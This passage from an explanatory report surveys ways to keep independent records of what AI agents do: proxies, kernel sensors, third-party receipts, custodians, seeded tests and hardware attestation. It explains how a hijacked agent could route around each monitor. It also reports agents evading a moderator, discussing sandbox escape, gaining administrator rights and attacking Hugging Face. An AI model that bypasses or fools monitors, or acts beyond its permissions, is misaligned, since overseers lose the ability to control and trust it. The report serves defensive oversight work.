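These discrepancies make the exact results hard to rely on. The receipts allowed the agent's actions to be reconstructed perfectly in 85% of episodes, which fits poorly with the claim that no operation escapes detection. Gupta also reports no test in which the harness sent the Verifier Stack false data. The experiment therefore measures how quickly an auditor can react to receipts, assuming the receipts are true.

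### A proxy records what passes through it

A proxy has a better basis for its records because it handles the request itself. Agent Receipts offers one for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. In *Every MCP Tool Call My AI Makes Now Gets a Signed Receipt*, Jongerius explains that the proxy sits between the agent's software and the tool and signs a receipt for every call. If the agent's software sends a $40 refund but logs it as $4, the proxy's receipt will contain the hash of the $40 request. Jongerius adds that readers can verify a receipt without trusting the proxy "after the fact". They still have to trust that the proxy recorded the call correctly.

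A proxy records only the traffic that reaches it. If the shop's agent has a shell and the payments password, it can run a script that connects directly to the payments company and issues a refund, and the refund won't appear in the proxy's log. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) states the same limit for any method of attaching a recorder to a harness. Security engineers call the missing property complete mediation, which requires every action of the relevant kind to pass through the recorder.

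The shop could come close to complete mediation for refunds by storing the payments password only in the proxy, which adds it to each request, and blocking every other network connection from the agent's account to the payments company. A script could then issue a refund only through the proxy. Encryption would no longer hide the refund amount from the proxy, because the proxy has to handle each request in readable form to add the password.

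Pipelock's developer, Waldrep, warns in *Mediator Receipts* that the proxy cannot separate itself from the agent. The operator has to maintain that separation by running the proxy under another user account, in a separate group of containers with its own network rules, or behind some equivalent barrier. If the proxy runs under the agent's account, Waldrep writes, it is only a recorder that the agent could control.

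An MCP proxy can record every tool call and still miss a retry. The proxy sits in front of the payments tool, so if the network library inside that tool repeats a refund request, the proxy records only one call and one success. A proxy between the tool and the payments company would receive both requests.

### Recording the traffic with the model

Some proxies sit between the harness and the model's provider and record which actions the model requested. Atested, which makes one, acknowledges that its proxy cannot observe what happens after the proxy allows an action. Atested sorts requests by how much their text reveals. An operation on a named file is clear, and a well-known command such as "git push" is fairly clear, assuming that the program called "git" really is git. A request to run a script reveals only the script's name, and encoded text may reveal nothing. Atested's standard policy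 blocks scripts and encoded commands unless the operator approves them. This is sensible when the proxy cannot interpret a request, but a coding agent that writes and runs scripts all day could need many approvals.

Complete mediation is easier to achieve on this side, because the harness cannot work without the model's replies. Dai and colleagues relied on this to build the outside log that exposed the falsified aider records. A process that the harness does not control saves every request to the model and every reply, links the entries in a hash chain, and gets the latest entry timestamped by a public service. A program then compares this log with the harness's record. An entry found only in the outside log was omitted from the harness's record, and an entry found only in the harness's record was invented or altered.

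Each harness stores its record differently, so Dai and colleagues wrote a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each format. They also had to exempt text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as error messages. The automatic comparison was essential, because just giving readers the outside log did not improve their judgement of the record. More basically, the log proves what the model wrote but not whether it was true.

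### A kernel sensor records effects without their meaning

A script run from the shell can bypass a proxy, but it still needs the kernel to start a process, open a file or make a network connection. On Linux, an administrator can record these requests with eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight this way, and they describe the kernel and the network as boundaries that an agent cannot avoid. This method works without the agent's cooperation or changes to its code.

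However, the kernel's log doesn't record whether the agent issued a refund. It might show that process 4127 sent 600 bytes to the payments company's address at 10:02, but those bytes could be a refund, a request for a list of refunds, or a failed login. Zheng and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what the agent was trying to do and what the system recorded.

The gap grows when an operator keeps only a summary. in-toto, a framework for signed statements about how software was built, includes a format called runtime-trace for reporting what a monitor observed. *Attestation predicate* describes how cicd-sensor, a monitor for automated software builds, fills in this format. The report lists the network addresses and domain names that the job contacted and how many times each security rule was triggered. It lists each address only once, so a job that issued two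 refunds would produce the same address list as a job that issued one. It omits file access and the details of individual events, which stay in the monitor's own logs.

cicd-sensor also leaves the signing to a later job, which downloads the finished file and signs it. That job observed nothing, so anyone who could replace the file in between could obtain a valid signature on a false one. The signing-oracle problem can therefore arise even when the original observer was independent.

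AgentSight narrows the gap by reading the agent's conversation with the model. It attaches probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, and copies the text while it is readable. It then matches each reply from the model with the system activity that followed, using three clues:

- whether the active process descends from the agent's process
- whether the activity began within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply
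- whether the two share text, such as a filename or a web address

In one test of AgentSight, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send an outside server a system file that lists user accounts. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second language model flagged the actions as not fitting the agent's task. The monitoring slowed three programming jobs by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, an average of 2.9%.

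The same technique could in principle read the amount of a refund before it is encrypted. But the probes attach to particular encryption libraries, so a script with its own encryption code could avoid them. The sensor would still record the connection, because the script must go through the kernel to connect.

### When the action comes an hour later

Suppose the hijacked support agent writes a refund script and schedules it to run in an hour. The operating system's scheduler will start the script, so the new process will not descend from the agent, and the delay will be far longer than half a second. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that AgentSight cannot connect such an action to the conversation that caused it.

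AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and stores the label in the kernel. When the agent's process writes a file, the file gets the label. A process that later opens or runs the file inherits the label, as does any network connection that process makes. The refund script's connection to the payments company would therefore be traceable to the original exchange, whoever started the script. In tests by Bao and colleagues, AgentLoupe found the source of both a scheduled script that gave an attacker remote access and a planted instruction that a second agent session followed.

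They also measured the cost of AgentLoupe and AgentSight on the same machine, averaging five runs of each task:

| Added running time | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the number of exchanges with the model varied from run to run. Compiling the program was even slightly faster with a version of AgentLoupe without the labels than with no monitor.

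Bao and colleagues call the links "definitive" but acknowledge that they have not measured how often the labels are wrong. A label can spread too far, such as when an unrelated program opens a file that the agent once edited, or fail to spread across a real connection. Two successful cases do not establish an error rate, so an investigator should treat a label as a lead and check the file and the process.

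### Comparing the three designs

The table assumes that the operator has set up each recorder properly and that the agent does not have administrator rights.

| | Signing daemon | Tool-call proxy | Kernel sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes for itself | Who sent each report, and when | The requests and responses that pass through it | Processes, file access and connections |
| Who holds the signing key | The daemon | The proxy | A later job for cicd-sensor; the AgentSight and AgentLoupe papers describe no signing |
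| What the agent would need to defeat it | Control of the harness, or permission to send reports | Another route to the service | Administrator rights, though its own encryption code could hide the text |
| Would it show a retried refund? | Only if the harness reports it | Only if the retry passes through the proxy | Perhaps as an extra connection |
| Would it show a refund sent by a script? | Only if something reports it | Only if the script has to use the proxy | As a connection, usually without the amount |

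### Joining the records

A proxy and a kernel sensor are more useful together, because the sensor can show whether traffic went around the proxy. If all legitimate refunds go through the proxy, the sensor should record only the proxy's process connecting to the payments company. If another process connects, something bypassed the proxy, and the investigator learns this without decrypting anything.

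An investigator can match individual actions across the records only if the entries have something in common. Zhao and colleagues recommend that each outside action carry a correlation identifier, a unique value that every recorder copies into its entry. The shop's proxy could create one for each refund and put it in the notes it sends to the payments company, so that each receipt matches one entry on the company's list. The kernel sensor cannot read the identifier in encrypted traffic, but it and the Agent Receipts daemon both record process numbers and times. An investigator needs to match the time as well as the process number, because operating systems reuse process numbers.

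A missing identifier can make a question permanently unanswerable. In an example constructed by Zhao and colleagues, the log entry for one email has no identifier and doesn't show which permission was used to send it. The server's permission records for that hour have also been lost. The auditor cannot determine whether anyone approved the email, even though the rest of the log is intact.

The recorders also have to save the details that determine an action's effect. Zhao and colleagues note that a current IETF draft on authorising agents requires an audit record to have at least seven fields. These include the requested action but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. A refund record could meet this minimum and still omit the amount, so the shop could not tell from it whether the refund was $40 or $400.

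### What the recorders still share

The daemon, the proxy and the sensor may use different code and different accounts, but if they run on the same machine, they share an administrator. A hijacked agent that gains administrator rights can read the daemon's key, replace the proxy and remove the sensor. OpenAI's agents gained such rights on a research cluster in July 2026. Moving the proxy to another machine would help, and some hardware can protect a recorder even from its own machine's administrator.

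How much the shop gains by recording from a separate process depends on whom it suspects. A hijacked agent with ordinary permissions has far less control over a properly isolated proxy than over its own log, so a clean record from the proxy is much more reassuring than one from the agent.

The benefit of recording from a separate process mostly disappears if the shop rents the agent and suspects the vendor. The vendor administers the machine, chooses which traffic must use the proxy, and can stop the sensor for a minute or send the daemon a false report. A signer outside the vendor's control would help, but Pipelock does not yet offer one, and Waldrep says it is still unclear who that signer should be.

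## What does a record kept by another party add?

If the shop suspects its vendor, a recorder on the vendor's machine offers little reassurance. Having another organisation run the recorder helps, even if the software stays the same. If an outside company runs the payments proxy, for example, the vendor can no longer delete the receipt for the second refund on its own. It would have to break into the other company or persuade someone there to help, and both are riskier than editing its own file.

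Three kinds of organisation could keep such a record. The service that receives the action, here the payments company, observes the request and carries it out. A custodian stores records that the operator writes. A provider, such as a cloud company or a bank, already keeps logs for its own purposes.

| Who keeps the record | What it observes for itself | What the vendor could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
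| The service | Requests that reach it, and its own response | Act where no service keeps a record |
| A custodian | When each of the vendor's records arrived | Submit a false record, or none |
| A cloud company or model provider | Connections, or the text sent to and from the model | Use a different provider, or change log settings it controls |
| A bank | Movements of money | Choose actions that move no money |

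The other party may also have an interest in what its record shows. If a fault at the payments company duplicated the refund, the company would benefit from a record showing two requests from the agent.

### How a service can report to the owner

The payments company's list shows both refunds. But if the vendor holds the account there, the shop has to ask the vendor for the list, and the vendor can edit it before handing it over. Juan Figuera's protocol Sello, described in *Notarized Agents*, would let the payments company report to the shop without going through the vendor.

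The shop first creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the shop holds the private key that decrypts it. The agent carries an authorisation token, a credential that it presents to services, and the token's issuer includes the shop's public key in it and signs the whole token. When the agent requests a refund, the following happens:

1. The payments company checks the signature on the token and takes the shop's public key from it.
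2. It makes the refund or refuses.
3. It writes a receipt containing the type of action, hashes of the request and response, the outcome (success, error or denied) and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own secret key.
6. It submits the receipt to a transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

To find out what the agent did, the shop computes the hash of the token and searches the log for every receipt that contains that hash. For each receipt, it checks the inclusion proof, looks up the payments company's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt. The vendor is not involved in these steps and cannot forge a receipt without the payments company's signing key.

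The shop's encryption key is inside the signed token because the agent delivers it. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could substitute a different key, and the shop would be unable to read the receipts. This protection depends on the issuer being trustworthy. A vendor that issued its own tokens could give the agent a second token that the shop had never seen, and the shop would not know which hash to search for.

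Sello would normally reveal a silent retry, because the payments company signs a receipt for each request it handles. But one of the protocol's rules could hide the retry. Because a dishonest service could sign an old event again, the owner treats receipts as duplicates if they come from the same second and have the same service key, token, action, request and response. The shop would therefore count two real refunds in one second as one if both responses were just "succeeded", but would count both if each response contained its own refund identifier.

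The receipt also leaves out the amount, unless the payments company adds it in an optional field. The shop can hash the request it thinks the agent sent and compare the result with the receipt, but this works only if it can reproduce the request exactly.

### Sello's cost and its gaps

In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt is 467 bytes, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds of computing time. The tests used a simulated log within the same program, so these times don't include reaching a public log. Figuera suggests that services submit receipts in the background after answering the agent. That would keep refunds fast, but a service that crashed after answering and before submitting could lose the receipt.

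The computation required therefore seems unlikely to deter services. A bigger problem is that the owner gets the benefit while the service does the work. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and sees three things that might change this: a legal requirement, payment systems that settle only when a service issues a receipt, or customers who will pay more for services that issue receipts. None of these exists yet for Sello.

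Even if many services adopt receipts, an agent that edits files on the vendor's machine produces none, because it contacts no service. The shop would see the same empty log if the agent had done nothing. Figuera suggests that selected services could send regular heartbeats during a session, but concedes that the operator could block them.

A service that colludes with the vendor can sign a false receipt. If a real action would have involved several services, a missing receipt from one of them might expose the lie. A $40 refund may involve only the payments company, so this check would not help the shop.

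The log's operator could also leave receipts out of its answer. Figuera describes three remedies: the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download the entire log, or services could submit each receipt to several logs. The first version of Sello guarantees none of these. Its reference log, Rekor, may not support searching by token hash without extra software.

Sello handles stolen signing keys better. Suppose a thief copies the payments company's key at 10:00 and the company revokes it as of noon. The shop rejects any receipt logged at noon or later, even if the receipt gives an earlier time, so the thief cannot get a new forgery accepted by backdating it. Forgeries logged between 10:00 and noon still pass.

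### Giving the operator's records to a custodian

An independent custodian can keep a record without help from the payments company. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the operator signs a record of every "material action", such as moving money, changing a contract or reading regulated data, and sends it to such a custodian. The custodian checks that the record continues the hash chain and has the next sequence number, adds it to an append-only store and returns a signed receipt with the time of admission. It must reject a record that arrives more than 300 seconds after the operator claims to have captured it.

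The main benefit is that the vendor must commit to a version of events early. A vendor that keeps its own log can wait for the shop to complain and then decide what the log should contain. With a custodian, it has to decide within minutes, usually before it knows which refunds anyone will dispute. It could still submit a record an hour late with a late capture time, but the delay would be visible.

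The custodian never observes the refund and depends on the vendor to report it. Emirdag argues that a gap in the numbering is evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the vendor's capture software. But suppression leaves a gap only if the software had already numbered the missing record. Emirdag also relies on keeping the signing key in separate tamper-resistant hardware. This prevents theft of the key, but an attacker who controls the software could still use the hardware to sign false records.

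In a draft that expired on 15 October 2026, Emirdag states that the guarantees are void if one organisation is both operator and custodian, and requires the custodian to have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. That requirement may be hard to meet in full, because a custodian that the vendor pays and can replace has a reason to avoid conflict with the vendor. If the two collude, a shop that relies only on the custodian's receipts cannot detect the collusion.

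### When the user, the agent and the service each keep a record

Neither the payments company nor the shop's employee knows both what the employee asked for and what the company paid. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, the agent and the service each record their own part. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents went wrong.

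The requests carry an "audit context", which includes an identifier for the whole task, a pointer to the preceding event, and the identities of the actor and the party it is acting for. Each recorder includes this context in its record. In the shop's case, the employee's single instruction and the payments company's two refunds would share a task identifier, so an auditor could connect them. The agent has to pass the identifier on, so a hijacked agent could omit or replace it. The draft allows the identifier to be put in a signed access token, which would make it harder to alter.

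The draft is inconsistent about who records an action. Its overview assigns action records to the agent, but its later definition says they are made where the action takes effect, which for a refund is at the payments company. The choice matters for independence because a record written by the agent's side is another self-report.

Kühlewind and Birkholz allow the process that hosts the agent to also act as its recorder, but warn that this creates "recorder-collusion threats". Their remedies are an independent recorder or registration in a transparency log. Registration is the weaker remedy, because a recorder that colludes with the agent can register a false record as easily as a true one. Registration only prevents the two from changing the record later. They acknowledge that the architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators that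 collude across all the roles.

This version is dated 7 September 2026 and was still the latest on 13 November. It keeps the collusion warning from the May 2026 version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, and adds a storage option. Two agents can send each other their records over the connection they already use, and each side stores what it receives. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an external store would. But the exchange leaves a copy with another organisation, so a vendor could not rewrite every copy alone, although it would have written the original.

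The proposal has no official standing so far. The IETF declined a request for a meeting on the subject in July, according to the document history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026).

### Logs that already exist

Cloud companies, model providers and banks already keep logs for billing, security and accounting, so nobody has to persuade them to adopt a protocol. A model provider's stored requests could show whether the model asked for one refund or two. A bank statement could confirm that the money left the account, although it may combine many refunds into one transfer.

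However, the vendor is often the provider's customer. A vendor that can shorten the retention period or switch off logging in its cloud account still controls the log, even though it is on another company's computers. The shop should therefore ask who can change the logging settings as well as who owns the machine. The shop may also need the vendor's permission, or a court order, to see the log.

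Ordinary logs proved their worth twice in 2026, in cases where the operator had not published what its agents had done.

### The wiki that kept deleted posts

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents posted answers for one another on DSEwiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were doing timed tasks that involved looking up information on the web. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there, under more than 3,700 names. A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history.

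The agents had tried to preserve the pages too. They noticed on 19 June that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies whose names started with "ZZZ", according to a timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), based on the researchers' report.

The researchers didn't need OpenAI's cooperation, unlike the outside investigators of the July attack, whose public report OpenAI could redact. The researchers asked a language model which kinds of website might let an agent post text through an ordinary page request, then searched the sites it suggested. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

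The edit history is good evidence that someone posted a particular text at a particular time, but weaker evidence of who posted it. The agents chose their own names, so a name such as "OpenAIResearcher" proves little. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service with many other customers. A better clue, which SiliconANGLE also reports, is that someone on OpenAI's own network browsed the wiki on 21 June and the editing stopped the next day. However, Willison lists one more burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. OpenAI's acknowledgement then settled the main question of attribution.

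The posts are still the agents' own accounts. The wiki's edit history can prove that an agent claimed to have found a way out of its sandbox, but not that the method worked. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) notes that the researchers acknowledge gaps in their understanding of what the agents did. It adds that some posts suggested ways to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators. If an agent had gained enough control of the site, the edit history might have become as unreliable as an in-process log.

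A site's log can be complete for that site and still show nothing about other sites, so one wiki's history covered only part of the agent activity. One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that further searches had found agent activity before and after the period in the original report. Volunteers were still finding new sites in mid-September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

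### How Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. A longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of how it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions.

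Hugging Face matched the actions in the agent's logs from a code sandbox, a separate environment in which the agent had run programs, with logs from its own servers. The sandbox logs contained the agent's commands, and the server logs could show what reached Hugging Face. Combining them probably helped separate real damage from decoy activity, a problem that SecurityBrief UK mentions. An investigator with only the agent's commands could easily mistake a decoy for an attack.

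The reconstruction dates the activity to the minute, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The investigators who worked from OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions and had to estimate them. The victim's record was better in this respect but still incomplete. Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of the agent's encrypted payloads, and its count of 17,600 actions includes only those it could recover.

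Hugging Face also acted before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised this when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

Hugging Face had its own reasons to present the facts favourably. In its first disclosure, it reported no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models or datasets, which is what its users would want to hear. Because a company has little reason to invent a break-in, the disclosure is stronger evidence that the attack happened than that nothing worse happened.

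### Estimating what both records missed

When two parties record the same actions, comparing their records can help estimate how complete each one is. Suppose log A, from the vendor's proxy, lists 480 actions in a month, and log B, made up of receipts from outside services, lists 450. Both logs include 432 of the same actions.

Log B works as a test of log A. Of the 450 actions in B, A also has 432, or 96%. If A recorded 96% of all actions, its 480 entries imply a total of 480 ÷ 0.96 = 500. The general formula is:

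estimated total = (entries in A × entries in B) ÷ entries in both = 480 × 450 ÷ 432 = 500

Ecologists use the same method, known as capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. The two logs contain 480 + 450 − 432 = 498 different actions, and the estimated total is 480 × 450 ÷ 432 = 500, so about two actions are in neither log.

| | In log B | Not in log B |
|---|---|---|
| In log A | 432 | 48 |
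| Not in log A | 18 | about 2 (estimated) |

Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance could put the last number anywhere from zero to about five. The most important assumption is that the two logs miss actions independently. Suppose the agent also took 50 actions through a script that bypassed both the proxy and the participating services. Neither log would record them, so the estimate would still be 500, but the true total would be about 550.

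For milder cases, let θ be the odds that A missed an action that B also missed, divided by the odds that A missed an action that B recorded. In this example, the number of actions missing from both logs is 2 × θ. If the gaps are unrelated, θ is 1 and two actions are missing from both. If θ is 10, 20 are missing. The two logs are not enough to calculate θ, because it depends on how many actions are in neither. A third record, such as a bank statement, can help if it lists actions absent from both.

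The estimate can also be too high. If 32 of the shared actions have no common identifier and the investigator fails to match them, the overlap falls to 400 and the estimated total rises to 540. The estimate also rises if the logs cover different kinds of action, such as tool calls in one and shell commands in the other, because the overlap is then small even when neither log is missing entries.

A custodian's copy of the vendor's log cannot serve as the second log. If the vendor sends all 480 of its records to a custodian, the formula gives 480 × 480 ÷ 480 = 480, which suggests that nothing is missing, but the result only shows that the vendor copied its own log completely. The two logs have to come from separate observations, preferably made by different organisations, which are less likely to share a fault.

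Wijk and colleagues used half of this method when they checked OpenAI's transcripts against a sample of messages from the agents' board.

### Planting test actions

A seeded test needs no second log, because the tester already knows what the first should contain. The shop could arrange 300 harmless test refunds and check whether the vendor's log contains them all. If the log misses a share p of refunds at random, the chance that all 300 appear is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% for p = 1%. So if all 300 do appear, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

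If the log has missed none of n test actions, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. The 100 test refunds suggested earlier for finding bugs would give a limit of about 3%, and a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. If the log missed one of the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%. Even with a limit of 1%, nearly 100 of 10,000 refunds could be unrecorded.

These figures apply only to actions like the planted ones. If all 300 refunds go through the refund tool, the test gives no information about refunds sent by a script. The shop could split the test into 150 of each, but a perfect result would then only put the limit for each route at about 2%. The vendor also must not be able to recognise the test refunds, or it could log those carefully and leave out others. Test customers who place ordinary orders and ask for refunds would be harder to spot than a batch of refunds from the shop's own account.

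Seeding can also check the two-log estimate. If all 300 planted actions appear in log A or log B, the share that both logs miss is probably below 1%, or fewer than five of the 500 actions in the example. That would rule out 50 missing actions on the routes the shop tested, but not on routes it did not test.

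## What makes an external monitor hard to subvert?

Test refunds can reveal that a recorder missed something, but they don't stop an agent from interfering with it. Security engineers faced a similar problem in 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share computers and had to assume that a legitimate user might write hostile programs. Their answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

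- It runs on every attempt, without exception.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An AI agent with a shell is much like that user, because it has valid permissions and can write programs. The requirements therefore also apply to an agent's monitor, which here means a recorder outside the agent's process that can also raise alerts or block actions.

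### Applying the requirements to an agent

A monitor that runs on every attempt provides complete mediation, which the shop could approach by keeping the payments password in its proxy. Under the 1972 design, any program allowed to skip the monitor becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standards. Suppose the shop lets a nightly accounting script issue refunds directly. If the agent can edit that script, it can bypass the monitor, so the shop has to protect and inspect the script as carefully as it does the monitor.

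A monitor's stored records and signing key need protection against tampering, and so do its settings, its software updates and the route by which its alerts reach a person, as OpenAI's two cases in October 2026 showed.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the monitor be small enough to check in full. The 1972 "Computer Security Technology Planning Study" called for such a mechanism and questioned the value of hiring a team to break into a system, because a team can find no flaw even when one exists. Nobody can check a language model in full, since nobody can list its responses to every possible text. An operator can still use one to look for suspicious behaviour by running it on a copy of the records, where it can raise alerts but can't change the originals. If an agent's text misleads the model, someone else can still read the original records.

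### Design rules for the monitor

The monitor should run on a separate machine, or at least in a separate virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor isolates it from others on the same hardware. With this separation, an agent that gains administrator rights on its own machine does not also gain them on the monitor's, although the operator still administers both.

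Records should travel only from the agent's machine to the monitor. The machine can add records to the monitor's store but cannot read, edit or delete them, or send the monitor commands. If the link is strictly one-way, the machine gets no confirmation that a record was stored, so it cannot wait for confirmation before issuing, for example, a refund. Placing the monitor in the request's path avoids this problem, because the monitor can store the record first and then forward the refund request itself.

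The monitor should interpret as little of the agent's text as possible. If the code that interprets refund notes has a bug, a carefully written note could crash the monitor or take it over. The monitor can store the request as raw bytes and read only a few fields in a fixed format, such as the charge number and the amount. Other software can interpret the rest later, on another machine. Storing the original bytes would also have preserved the boundaries between arguments that Zhou's translation step lost.

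The agent should have no right to change the monitor's settings or alerts, even through someone else's account. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to ensure this. The public review draft, which the US research organisation MITRE wrote with two companies, divides the list of approved software in two. The platform's supplier approves the kernel and the monitoring software, and the customer approves its own applications but cannot override the supplier's choices. An agent that obtained a customer administrator's password could then deploy a harmful application, but could not approve a modified monitor. If the shop distrusts the company that rents it the agent, that company must not control the supplier's part of the list either.

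### AEGIS, a monitor for agents on supercomputers

Supercomputer users share storage and often machines, so an agent may read instructions that another user has hidden in a file and act on them with its owner's full permissions. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) presents AEGIS, which is designed to detect a hijacked agent's subsequent actions.

AEGIS follows several of the design rules. Before a job starts, a signed profile lists the files, network addresses and tools that the agent may use, and how much data it may send. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive profile. A collector on each machine records file access, network connections and new programs through the kernel. Every second, it sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile. The verifier also checks for patterns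 across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. It can order the job scheduler to slow an agent, cut off its access to files, suspend it or end its job.

Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on one 256-core machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them. The results mostly reflect how often the collector reported:

| Reporting interval | Median time to detection | Verifier's share of processor time |
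|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

Detection took half the reporting interval because the researchers launched each attack midway between two reports. By the time of detection, the agent had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. A refund request can be that small, so this kind of monitor might report the second refund only after the agent had sent the request. A proxy that checks each request before forwarding it could block the refund.

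The collector adds more overhead than the verifier. In tests that only opened or read files, opening took 24% longer and reading took 28% longer. In simulated workloads with ten agents, the total overhead ranged from 0.33% for heavy computation to 3.87% for jobs that mainly read and write data.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 ordinary actions, but by the 3 ÷ n rule, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Its detection rate depends on an optional component, off by default, that searches for known malicious phrases. Without it, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks in a separate set of controlled tests, while simpler defences built for comparison caught at most two.

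"Attestation" in the paper's title means a signed report about behaviour. The report is only as reliable as the collector, and Li and colleagues assume that the collector and the kernel are trustworthy. An agent that gained administrator rights on its machine could send the verifier summaries that falsely show no misbehaviour. These summaries would pass the verifier's signature check because AEGIS cannot prove that the genuine collector produced them.

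### How a machine proves which software it started

Remote attestation provides that kind of proof. It often relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a signing key and several registers for measurements, which are usually hashes of software. The chip doesn't inspect the machine itself. *Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, 2021), an early draft of the RATS document, explains that another component has to supply the measurements.

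Measured boot makes those measurements hard to fake. Each program that runs while the machine is starting measures the next one before handing over control. The TPM combines each measurement with the register's current value:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

A platform configuration register (PCR) maintains a hash chain inside the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) chip. Software can add a measurement to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice.

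The toy hash function from the refund log (multiply by 7, add, keep the last two digits) shows how this works. The register starts at zero. Suppose the approved bootloader, which starts the kernel, has a measurement of 12, the approved kernel 30 and the approved monitor 25. Someone then alters the kernel, which changes its measurement to 31.

| Program measured | Register with the approved kernel | Register with the altered kernel |
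|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 14 | 15 |
| Monitor | 23 | 30 |

The altered kernel could start a fake monitor and report the genuine monitor's measurement of 25. But the bootloader measured the kernel before it ran, so the register ends at 30 instead of 23. A program can report a false measurement of what it starts next, but only after its own measurement is in the register. The first program is an exception because nothing runs before it to measure it. In Birkholz and colleagues' example in the RATS architecture, this program is in read-only memory and the manufacturer vouches for it.

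To convince the shop, the monitor's machine then has to answer a challenge:

1. The verifier sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. Engineers call this signed evidence a quote.
3. The verifier checks the signature, confirms through the manufacturer that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
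4. It compares the register values with reference values for the approved software and signs a result.
5. The shop, as relying party, decides whether the result is good enough for its purpose.

The nonce shows that the chip signed the quote after the verifier sent the challenge, so the vendor cannot replay a quote from last month, when the machine was still running the approved software. Even with a nonce, the measurements in the quote may date from a restart weeks earlier.

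The shop can send the evidence to a verifier itself, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to an employer's background check, or the vendor can obtain a result and present it to the shop, which they compare to a traveller's passport. Either can work, but the vendor may present an old result, so the shop should check its age. The shop should also find out who supplied the reference values. If the vendor wrote a monitor that ignores some refunds and supplied the monitor's hash as the approved value, the attestation would still succeed.

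### What a valid attestation proves

| Claim | Does a valid attestation support it? |
|---|---|
| The machine loaded the approved version of the monitor | Yes |
| The machine has a genuine chip from the stated maker | Yes, if the maker's keys are safe |
| The monitor's code is correct | No, only that it matches the approved code |
| The monitor received true information | No |
| Every refund passed through the monitor | No |
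| The monitor is still unaltered an hour later | No, that needs another check |

The evidence may also come from the wrong machine. The vendor could run the approved monitor on one computer, answer every challenge from there, and send its refunds through another. To prevent this, Spina and colleagues require the evidence to identify the public key that secures the network connection. Whoever connects can then check that the machine at the other end is the attested one. The check fails if a separate device decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic on the way, as many load balancers do. Spina and colleagues expect this limitation to affect most real deployments.

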